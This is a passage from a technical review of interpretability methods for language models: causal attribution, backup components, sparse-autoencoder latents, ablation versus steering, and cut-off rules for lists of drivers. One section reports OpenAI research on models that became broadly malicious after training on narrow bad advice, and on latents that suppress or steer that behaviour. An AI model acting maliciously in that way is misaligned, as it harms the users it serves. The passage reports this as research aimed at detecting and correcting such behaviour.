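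*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with input features. A model outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise, ignoring a third input, x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. No combination of removals raises x₁ − x₂ above 1, so the output never changes and x₁ gets a score of zero, the same as x₃.

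Their remedy is to test the feature on other inputs near the current one and to combine necessity and sufficiency into one probability. Let A be the event that someone perturbs the feature, and B the event that the prediction changes. The probability of necessity, PN, applies to cases where both happened, and is the chance that the prediction would have stayed the same without the perturbation. The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to cases where neither happened, and is the chance that perturbing the feature would have changed the prediction. The combined score is

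PNS = PN · P(A and B) + PS · P(neither A nor B),

and the method searches for the neighbourhood of inputs in which this is highest. Feature x₃ still scores zero. Feature x₁ can score above zero because a neighbourhood that keeps x₁ near 1 may include x₂ = −0.5, where setting x₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. One weakness is that the method represents "not perturbing the feature" by perturbing all the others instead, so its PN compares two perturbations, which is not quite what the definition requires.

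### Backups in the theory of actual causation

Philosophers call the problem with c and d overdetermination. It comes from the theory of actual causation, which is about what caused a particular outcome rather than what can cause outcomes of that kind. Under the simple counterfactual test, which David Lewis made precise in 1973, C is a cause of E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal research on neural networks takes this test for granted and so systematically misses causes that have a backup.

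If two rocks hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, neither rock counts as a cause of the break under the test. Lewis knew that an effect need not depend directly on its cause, so he extended the definition to chains in which each event depends on the one before. Chains don't help with the rocks, or with c and d, because the outcome doesn't depend on either one alone at any step.

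Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the analyst hold other variables fixed. In simplified form, their definition from 2005 says that c being on is a cause of y = 3 if there is a way to fix some of the other variables such that

- y is no longer 3 when c is switched off, and
- y is still 3 when c stays on.

Fixing d at off satisfies both conditions, since y is 2 without c and 3 with it. So c is a cause, and by the same argument so is d. The second condition rules out false causes. Without it, one could fix a at off, switch b off, see that y is 1 instead of 3, and conclude that b is a cause. But y is also 1 when b stays on, so b fails the second condition.

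Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that other variables may be held only at the values they actually had. Since d was on, c alone is no longer a cause of y = 3, but c and d together are. An experimenter tests for this kind of joint cause by removing both features at once.

Holding other variables at their values from the original run reveals a backup that becomes active only after a feature is removed. Suppose the output is 1 whenever c or d is on, and d comes on only if c is off. In the original run, c is on and d is off. Removing c leaves the output at 1 because d comes on. If we hold d off, removing c lowers the output to 0. In a language model, an experimenter can do the same by saving later activations from the original run and writing them back after removing the earlier feature.

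A removal test may also miss a feature because an output can depend on a later feature, and that feature on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, removing an early feature may leave the output unchanged even though that feature determines a later one that drives the output. The output does depend on the first variable in such a chain if every path passes through the middle variable and setting the first can give the middle one every value it can take. Mueller considers these conditions unlikely to hold for single neurons, attention heads or latents, because a network has so many parallel paths.

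Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a small language model, continuing a numbered list. Earlier researchers had mapped the latents that affected the choice of the next number, and one latent, for "the next item in a sequence", appeared to have nothing upstream feeding it. Mueller instead treated that latent's activity as the output and found a chain from latents for particular numbers, to latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences. Mapping every such local influence would soon produce an unreadable graph, so someone who only wants to edit the model's answers may reasonably leave these latents out.

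### Backup components in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first known backups in a language model in 2022, using prompts like the one about John and Mary. When they ablated the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the right name, other heads took over part of the work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported something similar for factual recall, where ablating one attention layer made another layer's effect larger. It also raised the question of whether the layer responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates.

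*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same behaviour in ordinary text. It replaced individual heads' outputs with those from other inputs, at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Compensation appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from head to head.

These findings suggest that a backup component switches on when the main one is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the supposed backups were already active in the intact model, where some components push against the main one, and that removing the main one releases this opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because a switch and a steady opposition can produce the same result at one ablation strength.

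They therefore varied the strength of the intervention. Their prompts came in pairs, one true statement and one false, which the model had to judge. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activity on the two prompts, and Δ its activity on the partner prompt minus its activity on the current one. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activity, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the activity of the opposite prompt. At each dose they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, by giving r the value it takes on the partner prompt in the same altered model. If r switches on only when the neuron fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If r opposes the neuron steadily, its contribution should follow a straight line,

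E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

The experiments covered one model each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, swapping the activity of one or two neurons removed 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One Gemma neuron lowered the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model but raised it by 3.9 under a strong dose. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were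 counterweights.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch between the normal state and its opposite, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that five doses can't rule out a gently curved response. The response levels off beyond full inversion. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about components in general, because the researchers picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

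In the five-feature model, the effect of adding d is 1 − c, so removing c makes d matter without changing d itself. An experimenter who removes c and then finds that d supports the output has learned what d does without c. With c in place, d does nothing, and the Gemma neuron was even working against the right verdict. Whether such a component is a driver therefore depends on which other components are active.

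### Name latents in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed latents in GPT-2 small on the same kind of task. The prompts, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", used 16 names. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations at the last token of the prompt. Every name had at least one latent whose average activity was 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer and at most 7 when it was the repeated name.

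These latents are selective enough to look like the model's representation of the answer. Removing each of the ten most selective ones lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the answer was the name that latent responds to, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The logit difference is normally about 3.7, so the latents contribute to the right answer but are not necessary for it.

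Removing fifteen latents together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33 and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. The experiment gives little support for that conclusion, because the ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so removing all ten removes only one relevant latent on most prompts. If each of the 16 names is equally common, ten separate effects of 0.67 should lower the overall average by about 0.42, and the measured fall was 0.39. Accuracy had already fallen to 98.4% after the first removal. Testing for redundancy would require removing several latents that support the same name. The model might have other pathways, but the name latents may also just have weak effects. The fifteen latents accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so other features could carry the answer.

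Munigety also compared selectivity with causal effect across the ten latents. Selectivity was a latent's activity when its name was the answer, divided by its activity when its name was the repeated one. Its correlation with the effect of removal was −0.56, so removing the more selective latents tended to have a smaller effect. For example, the latent for "Sid" had a ratio of 322 and an effect of 0.34, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16.

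This is weak evidence because there are only ten latents, and the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. The effects are also unstable. In another experiment with the original wording, removing the "Sid" latent had an effect of 0.85 instead of 0.34. Still, the data give no reason to think that the most selective latents have the largest effects.

Munigety reworded the prompts to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The model still solved the task, and the latents were still strongly active, with average activations of 27 to 44. But the average effect of removing one fell to 0.42, from 0.89 in the matching test with the original wording. For "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08, and for "Mary" only from 0.92 to 0.74. Changing just the places and objects reduced the average effect only to 0.79.

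On names the SAE had not seen in training, three latents outside the ten were the most active. So a latent can keep detecting its name after losing most of its influence on the answer, and a list of name latents may not cover new names.

### Latents that respond and latents that act

A latent may also fail to respond to the feature it supposedly represents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of these 22, the paper identified the latent with the best-matching decoder direction and removed it on inputs containing only that feature. It then divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. In a well-trained SAE the median ratio was 169, so most removals affected the intended output far more than the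 others.

For two of the 22 features, however, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, although the directions matched almost perfectly. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the same was true for 17 of the 22. The audit's headline figure of up to 77% causally inert features is presented as covering only features that passed a standard matching test, but it counts all 22 matches, including those that failed. When the experiment was repeated, 3 of the 18 matches that passed the test in the degraded SAE were inert, and 2 of 22 were again inert in the good SAE.

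The failures in the good SAE occur because the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE assigns a single latent to the line. Since a latent's activity can't be negative, it responds to only one feature of the pair. One such latent was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, so removing it did nothing to feature 8. But forcing the latent to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs. The latent therefore counts as a non-driver of feature 8 when tested by removal, but as a strong driver when tested by steering.

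The steering result is real, but it concerns the decoder direction, because the latent never takes a negative value. We don't know whether many latents in language models are like this. The same audit tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found matching latents for only seven, even under a looser standard. One of those seven latents was never active when its concept was present, but seven is too small a sample to estimate a rate.

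In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately measured how latents respond to input and how they affect output, using 100 random latents per layer in two Gemma 2 models. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the model's weights. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steered strongly with the latent on the prompt "In my experience," and recorded the increase in probability of the best-ranked token on the list, weighted by its rank.

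Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school" over and over. Steering with a latent in layer 22 that has an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

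Output scores are useful for choosing latents to steer with. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, filtering out latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with lower scores from an earlier study, so the filter explains only part of it. Simply prompting the model scored about 1.07 in that earlier study.

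A low output score is poor evidence that a latent has no influence. The score comes from one prompt and counts only the tokens that the latent promotes directly. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may play intermediate roles. Such a latent could strongly affect later layers, like the number latents that Mueller traced in Pythia.

Boosting and suppressing the same latent can also have very unequal effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) again studied the models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice, this time examining the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most during that training. Boosting some of them made the malicious models behave well again. Boosting the most effective one, which is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's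 reply, reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every such model.

Suppressing these latents in the original model had much less effect. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had limited ability to cause bad behaviour, whereas latents for malicious personas could steer the model towards either. OpenAI describes the malicious latents as active drivers and the helpful ones as protective features.

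Redundancy could explain the difference. If several latents support good behaviour in the original model, suppressing one leaves the others, just as removing c leaves d. After the bad training many of them are weak, so boosting one has a visible effect, like turning on c when d is off. The study doesn't test this explanation. Suppressing several helpful latents together would test it and show whether "protective" latents differ in kind from drivers or just have more backups.

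### Objections to removal and steering

Because of backups, some researchers avoid removing single latents. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studies how Gemma-3-4B represents its assistant persona and other characters, and gives two reasons why removal understates a latent's role. An SAE may split one feature across several latents, so removing one leaves the rest. The model can also read the same information at more than one token, so removing it at one position may change little. In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed a behaviour it was known to be tied to, so the researchers steered in both directions instead.

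Steering avoids false negatives of this kind but is prone to false positives. Adding a large enough vector to the activations will change the text somehow, even if the model never uses that direction. Danilov and colleagues tested this by steering with 50 random directions at each of three layers, using the same strengths as for real latents. A direction passed their test if a judge model found the same effect in at least 10 of 12 generated texts under at least two of six conditions. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 random directions passed, so a consistent visible effect is weak evidence that a latent matters.

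The kind of effect distinguished latents from random directions more clearly. Among those that passed, 69 to 85% of random directions had no consistent effect across at least four of the six conditions, compared with 21 to 26% of latents. None of the 86 random directions made characters behave like an AI assistant, while 15 of 529 latents did. If random directions had this effect as often as latents at the same layers, three or four should have shown it. That none did is moderately good evidence that the assistant effect is specific to particular latents.

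Danilov and colleagues used a stricter control when they measured internal changes. They defined a direction that separates assistant replies from role-play replies, and measured how far steering with each latent moved the activations along it. A latent can move them along this direction just because its decoder direction overlaps with it. They therefore steered with 40 random latents, fitted a line that predicts the movement from the overlap, and counted only the movement beyond that prediction. One latent moved the activations towards the assistant by 3.4 standard deviations more than predicted. Another, which makes characters refer to themselves as an AI, unexpectedly moved them towards role-play.

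These controls show whether an effect is specific to a latent, but not whether the latent has that effect in ordinary use. Testing that requires reducing the latent's activity on prompts where it is already active. The toy model's latent for features 1 and 8 would fail this test for feature 8, since it is never active on that feature. Steering a separate model, as OpenAI's attribution study did with its "provocative" latent, can't replace the test. If the behaviour persists after the latent is removed, the latent may still be one of several backups, so a negative result needs a follow-up that also removes the likely backups or holds them fixed.

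Edits can also push activations outside their normal range, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it usually works. The repeated "school" is a clear example. The best control is to limit edits to values that the feature takes on real prompts and to try several strengths. Ahmad and colleagues claim their linear law only for values between the feature's normal activity and its activity on the partner prompt. Danilov and colleagues used a quarter and a half of a typical peak activity for their internal measurements, and twice the peak when they judged the text. Measuring side effects also helps. AxBench scores the fluency of the steered text, OpenAI counted incoherent answers, and the toy audit compares the change in the target with changes everywhere else.

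Even then, a value that is normal for one feature may be abnormal in combination with the others, as with interventional filling. A researcher who uses only observed combinations must treat c and d as one unit.

Zero and mean ablation can also give different results. If a latent's activity is 0.5 and its average is 1, zero ablation lowers the activity and mean ablation raises it, so the two may move the output in opposite directions.

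The doses of Ahmad and colleagues make it possible to compare the two. Solving their formula for λ gives the dose of any replacement value v:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The earlier latent has an activity of 6 on the current prompt, 2 on the other prompt and 1 on average, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Its dose is normally 1. Patching changes the dose to −1, mean ablation to −1.5 and zero ablation to −2, which are reductions of 2, 2.5 and 3. If these lower the output by 1, 1.25 and 1.5, the three interventions agree, since each changes the output by 0.5 per unit of dose. If the effect per unit differs, the response is curved, and the researcher has to decide which change matters for the question. Zero ablation measures the effect of the latent's presence, mean ablation the effect of its departure from the average, and patching the effect of its difference between the two prompts.

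## Where the line between drivers and non-drivers is drawn

Every criterion so far gives each feature a score, and the scores rarely fall into two clear groups, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off to get a list of drivers. Anyone who acts on the list will treat features just above and just below the cut-off differently, even though they may be nearly alike.

### Four ways to cut a ranking

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, as OpenAI did with its lists of 100 latents. A score threshold keeps every feature that scores above a set value. A share rule adds features from the highest score down until they account for a set share of the total score, such as 80%. An error-rate rule keeps as many features as possible while limiting the expected proportion of false discoveries among them.

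With every feature on in the five-feature model, the interventional Shapley values are 1 for a, 0.25 each for c and d, and 0 for b and e. Different rules turn these scores into different lists:

| Rule | Features kept |
|---|---|
| Top two | a, and either c or d |
| Top three | a, c, d |
| Top four | a, c, d, and either b or e |
| Score above 0.3 | a |
| Score above 0.2 | a, c, d |
| 80% of the credit | a, and either c or d |
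| 90% of the credit | a, c, d |

A threshold of 0.3 drops both c and d, which together account for a third of the credit. A threshold of 0.2 gives the right list, but someone who doesn't know the wiring has no reason to prefer it to 0.3.

Selecting a fixed number of top-scoring latents means guessing how many drivers there are. A score threshold depends on the units of the output, since measuring y in units half as large doubles every score. A share rule, which selects the top latents until they make up a set share of the total score, avoids both problems but is sensitive to the many small scores in a large dictionary. Suppose one latent scores 10 and a thousand others score 0.02 each. The total is 30, so reaching 80% takes the top latent and 700 of the others, even though each of those scores only 1/500 as much as the top one. If the small scores are mostly estimation noise, then noise accounts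 for nearly all of the latents selected.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

When researchers test thousands of latents on limited data, some will seem related to the target by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, an existing statistical method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy. It has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature without using the target. The knockoffs must have the same correlations as the originals. More precisely, swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
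2. Fit one model that predicts the target from the features and their knockoffs together.
3. Compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ| for each feature, where βⱼ is its weight in the model and β̃ⱼ is the weight of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold τ for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ q,

and keep the features with W ≥ τ.

A feature is null if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known. A null feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −τ therefore estimates how many null features have W at or above τ. If 40 features have a W of at least 0.2 and 3 have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1, which just passes at q = 0.1. Under the method's assumptions, the expected proportion of null features among those selected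 (the false discovery rate) is then at most q.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule needs at least ten selections at q = 0.1. Knockoff selection finds nothing in the five-feature model, and a looser q wouldn't change that, because any knockoff of a would have to equal b and would therefore be identical to a.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 latents, and kept the 512 with the highest average activity. The target was the sentiment, positive or negative, of each of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. At q = 0.1 the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The rule allows at most 11 latents with a W of −0.158 or less, because it adds one to that count before dividing by 129, and 12/129 is 0.093 while 13/129 is 0.101.

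Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlation. The second claim doesn't follow, because the rule limits false discoveries but not missed ones. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Null latents should be evenly balanced around zero, so at most about 360 of the 512 can be null, which leaves roughly 150 with a real association. If a tenth of the 129 selected latents were false discoveries, only about 116 would be real. This rough estimate suggests that some of the latents that didn't pass the threshold also have a real association with sentiment.

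The way Enkhbayar built the knockoffs may also have hidden real associations. Every knockoff differs from its original by the same amount, which is limited by the most redundant combination of the 512 latents. A few near-duplicate latents could therefore make every knockoff almost identical to its original.

Enkhbayar treats the latents with the most negative W as actively misleading. But about half the null latents should have a negative W by chance, and some of those values will be far below zero. The reported "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4 compares the average W of the selected latents with the average absolute value of W among the rest. This is also weak evidence, because the latents were selected using W.

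The guarantee of a 10% error rate for the 129 selected latents requires knockoffs that match the latents' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed, but latent activity is never negative and is often exactly zero. One of the ten top-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. The real error rate could therefore differ from 10% by an unknown amount. Even if the latents were normally distributed, 10% would be an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it would not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false discoveries.

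The most important limit of a list of drivers is that the target was the dataset's label, so a latent that tracks a review's sentiment may have no effect on the next token Pythia-70M predicts. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association need not mean causal importance.

The test would come closer to measuring causal influence if it used the model's own output instead of the label. If the list of features were complete, a feature with no influence on the output would add no information, because the other features would already determine the output. Any feature that added information would therefore have to be a driver. This argument fails when the list is incomplete. For example, if someone left feature a off the list for the five-feature model, feature b would add information and could pass the test. Enkhbayar's list left out more than 32,000 latents and the reconstruction error.

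### Running the kept set and the rejected set

A researcher can check a cut more directly by intervening, running the model with only the kept features and then with only the rejected ones. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did both in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on several parts of Pythia-70M and treated each latent at each token, along with each reconstruction error, as a node in a network. They used integrated gradients, moving one component at a time, to estimate the effect of patching each node, and kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value.

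To test a kept set C, they set every other node to its average and measured the output m(C). Its faithfulness is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(M) is the output of the full model and m(∅) the output with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the kept set reproduces the full model's average output. They then calculated the same score for the rejected nodes, with the kept ones at their averages. That score should ideally be 0.

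The five-feature model shows why both tests are necessary. The table starts with every feature on and, for simplicity, removes features by setting them to 0.

| Kept set | y with only the kept set on | Faithfulness of the kept set | y with only the rest on | Faithfulness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| a, c | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| a, c, d | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c, d | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

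If the list contains only a, removing the rejected features one at a time never changes y, but removing them as a group lowers y to 2. If the list contains a and c, removing the rejected group has no effect, and only running the rejected features without the kept ones reveals that d can replace c. Neither test detects that b is unnecessary in the last row. Detecting that requires checking whether each kept feature is needed in at least one setting.

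Marks and colleagues applied these tests to subject-verb agreement in four types of phrase, using sentences they had not used to choose the nodes. On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing just a few of the top nodes eliminated the performance. Marks and colleagues note that the comparison with neurons is not quite fair, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, which are much coarser units than neurons. They also removed nodes only from layer 2 onward, since earlier nodes tend to respond to particular words that may not recur in new sentences.

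These averages are a poor guide to any one circuit. For phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with "does" and not "do", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 so that people could label every node by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It may accurately describe some of the drivers, but most of the model's performance depends on nodes that fell below the threshold.

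### Pruning attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use a share rule. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a sparse set of latents to predict the output of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. A graph for one prompt has nodes for the active latents, input tokens, reconstruction errors and most likely output tokens. Each edge shows one node's direct contribution to another.

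Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, with the edges along each path multiplied together:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep them as long as the running total stays within 80% of all influence. A second step keeps the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say that they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

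In the earlier example, the network passes 2a + c + d straight to the output, and here a latent h later subtracts cd. With everything on, the edges into the output have sizes 2, 1, 1 and 1, which rescale to 0.4 for a and 0.2 each for c, d and h. Half of the input to h comes from c and half from d, so each gains another 0.1. The influence scores are 0.4 for a, 0.3 each for c and d, 0.2 for h, and 0 for b and e. Taking absolute values keeps c and d from cancelling out as they did under a plain gradient. But an 80% rule still keeps a and only one of the two backups, because a accounts for 33% of the total influence, a and c for 58%, and a, c and d for 83%.

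Ameisen and colleagues report how the cut-off affected the graph for one prompt, on which the model had to complete an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from nodes the graph can account for rather than from errors, and it counts pruned nodes as errors. The scores don't show a natural point to stop pruning. Completeness is calculated from the graph, without running the model on the kept nodes alone, so it doesn't test the split the way faithfulness does.

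Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence ranking by ablating every latent in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence scores predicted these changes better than direct edges or activity did. The influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second latent of ablating the first. This is reasonable evidence that latents near the top of the ranking matter more than those near the bottom, but it doesn't show that the pruned latents have no combined effect.

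Even before pruning, the graph omits some drivers. It contains only active latents, although an inactive one can also matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers requires knowing why these latents stayed off. The graph also treats attention as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but doesn't show how the repeated "Aunt" directs attention to the earlier "Sally".

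### The cut-off inside the autoencoder

Some SAEs exclude latents before anyone ranks them. A TopK SAE calculates an encoder score for every latent, keeps the k largest positive scores as activities and sets all other activities to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, asks what happens to latents near this cut-off after an intervention on a latent in the previous layer.

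Li's margin is how far a latent's score would have to move for the latent to enter or leave the selection. Suppose the cut-off is 1.00 and a latent scores 0.99. If an intervention raises its score by 0.02, its activity jumps from 0 to 1.01. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts no change for this latent. Li's margin graph adds the predicted change to every score and then selects the top k again.

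Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two adjacent layers. Removing a single latent in the earlier layer changed the selection in the later one in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activity. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph reduced the median error, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.739 to 0.121. Most of this improvement came from repeating the top-k selection. On a pair of SAEs without a top-k rule, where activity rises smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075.

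Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted activities back into the later layer, ran the rest of Pythia-70M, and compared the resulting change in its preference for the right verb form with the change the intervention caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

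Li traces this to the reconstruction error. When one latent replaces another at the cut-off, the SAE's reconstruction jumps, but the model's real activation barely moves because the reconstruction error shifts to compensate. Li's test held the error at its old value, so the jump passed into the model without that compensation. Many of the switches at the cut-off therefore reflect changes in the SAE's description of the activation more than changes in the activation itself. In this experiment, the newly active latents accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output.

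The latents just below the cut-off still carry information. Li used one SAE's latents to reconstruct the attribution graph of another SAE trained from a different random start. The reconstruction scored 0.85 with all latents and 0.47 with only the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop in score, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

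These results come from small models and one behaviour, and the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use a fixed threshold for each latent instead of a top-k rule. A simpler way to find out what an intervention does is to rerun the model with it. On a data-centre graphics processor, rerunning the model for all 48 interventions at a token took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

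### Controls for the size of a set

Removing dozens of latents at once may damage an answer whichever latents they are, so a large effect supports a list of drivers only if removing other sets of the same size has a smaller effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used several such controls in a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They ran each question once with this reasoning and once without, and recorded the latents that were active at the answer in both runs. They removed these latents from the run without reasoning and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

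The table gives the average over layers for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The controls use latents that were active only in the run without reasoning. One aims to match the number of shared latents, and the other aims to match the size of the change to the activation vector. The last column shows how much the probability changed when Wang and colleagues removed more latents on top of the shared ones.

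| Model | Shared latents | Control matched by number | Control matched by size of change | Most active latents, same number | Further change from removing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.795 | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.766 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.924 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.935 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.479 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.494 | 0.12 |
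| Gemma-2-9B | 0.810 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.819 | 0.073 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of the controls as close to zero and that of the shared latents as complete. The contrast is strong for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama, the controls had about half the effect of the shared latents, but the control sets were probably smaller. An average question had 13.5 shared latents and only 5.2 latents that were active solely in the run without reasoning, so most control sets drawn from the latter can't have been as large as the shared set. The latents that the criterion rejects in Llama may therefore be as influential individually as those it keeps.

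Choosing the same number of latents by activity alone worked about as well in every model. The experiment therefore shows that the shared latents matter, but gives little reason to think they matter because they are shared.

Removing more latents is a useful test because it checks the rejected latents with any backups in the kept set already removed. The result is hard to interpret, though, once the first removal has destroyed the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the probability had already fallen by 0.924, so it could hardly fall further, whatever the remaining latents do. In Gemma-2-2B, where the probability had more room to fall, the further change was a quarter as large as the original effect. Running the rejected latents without the shared ones, as Marks and colleagues did, and measuring a logit difference would avoid much of this problem.

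Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the whole activation vector with the contribution of the shared latents alone. Averaged over the three multiple-choice datasets, this restored 105% of the answer's probability, while random sets of the same size restored 45%. The excess over 100% suggests that some of the discarded activity was lowering that probability. In Llama, random sets restored more than 90%, but they came from all the latents active in the run without reasoning. About 70% of those latents were shared in that model, so a random set contained most of the shared latents.

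Testing on new prompts guards against overestimating the effect of a set of features. A set chosen for its effect on certain prompts will usually look better on those prompts than on others, as the truth latents of Tiwari and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues chose a new set for every question, so their results include no fixed list to test on other questions.

### How many interventions are enough

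A set-level test on a few hundred prompts still gives only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns such estimates into claims with a stated margin of error. The evaluator declares which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average of Y over the declared prompts and interventions. With n independent tests, fixed in advance, the observed average lies within

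√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence this takes 738 tests, and for a margin of 0.01 it takes 18,445.

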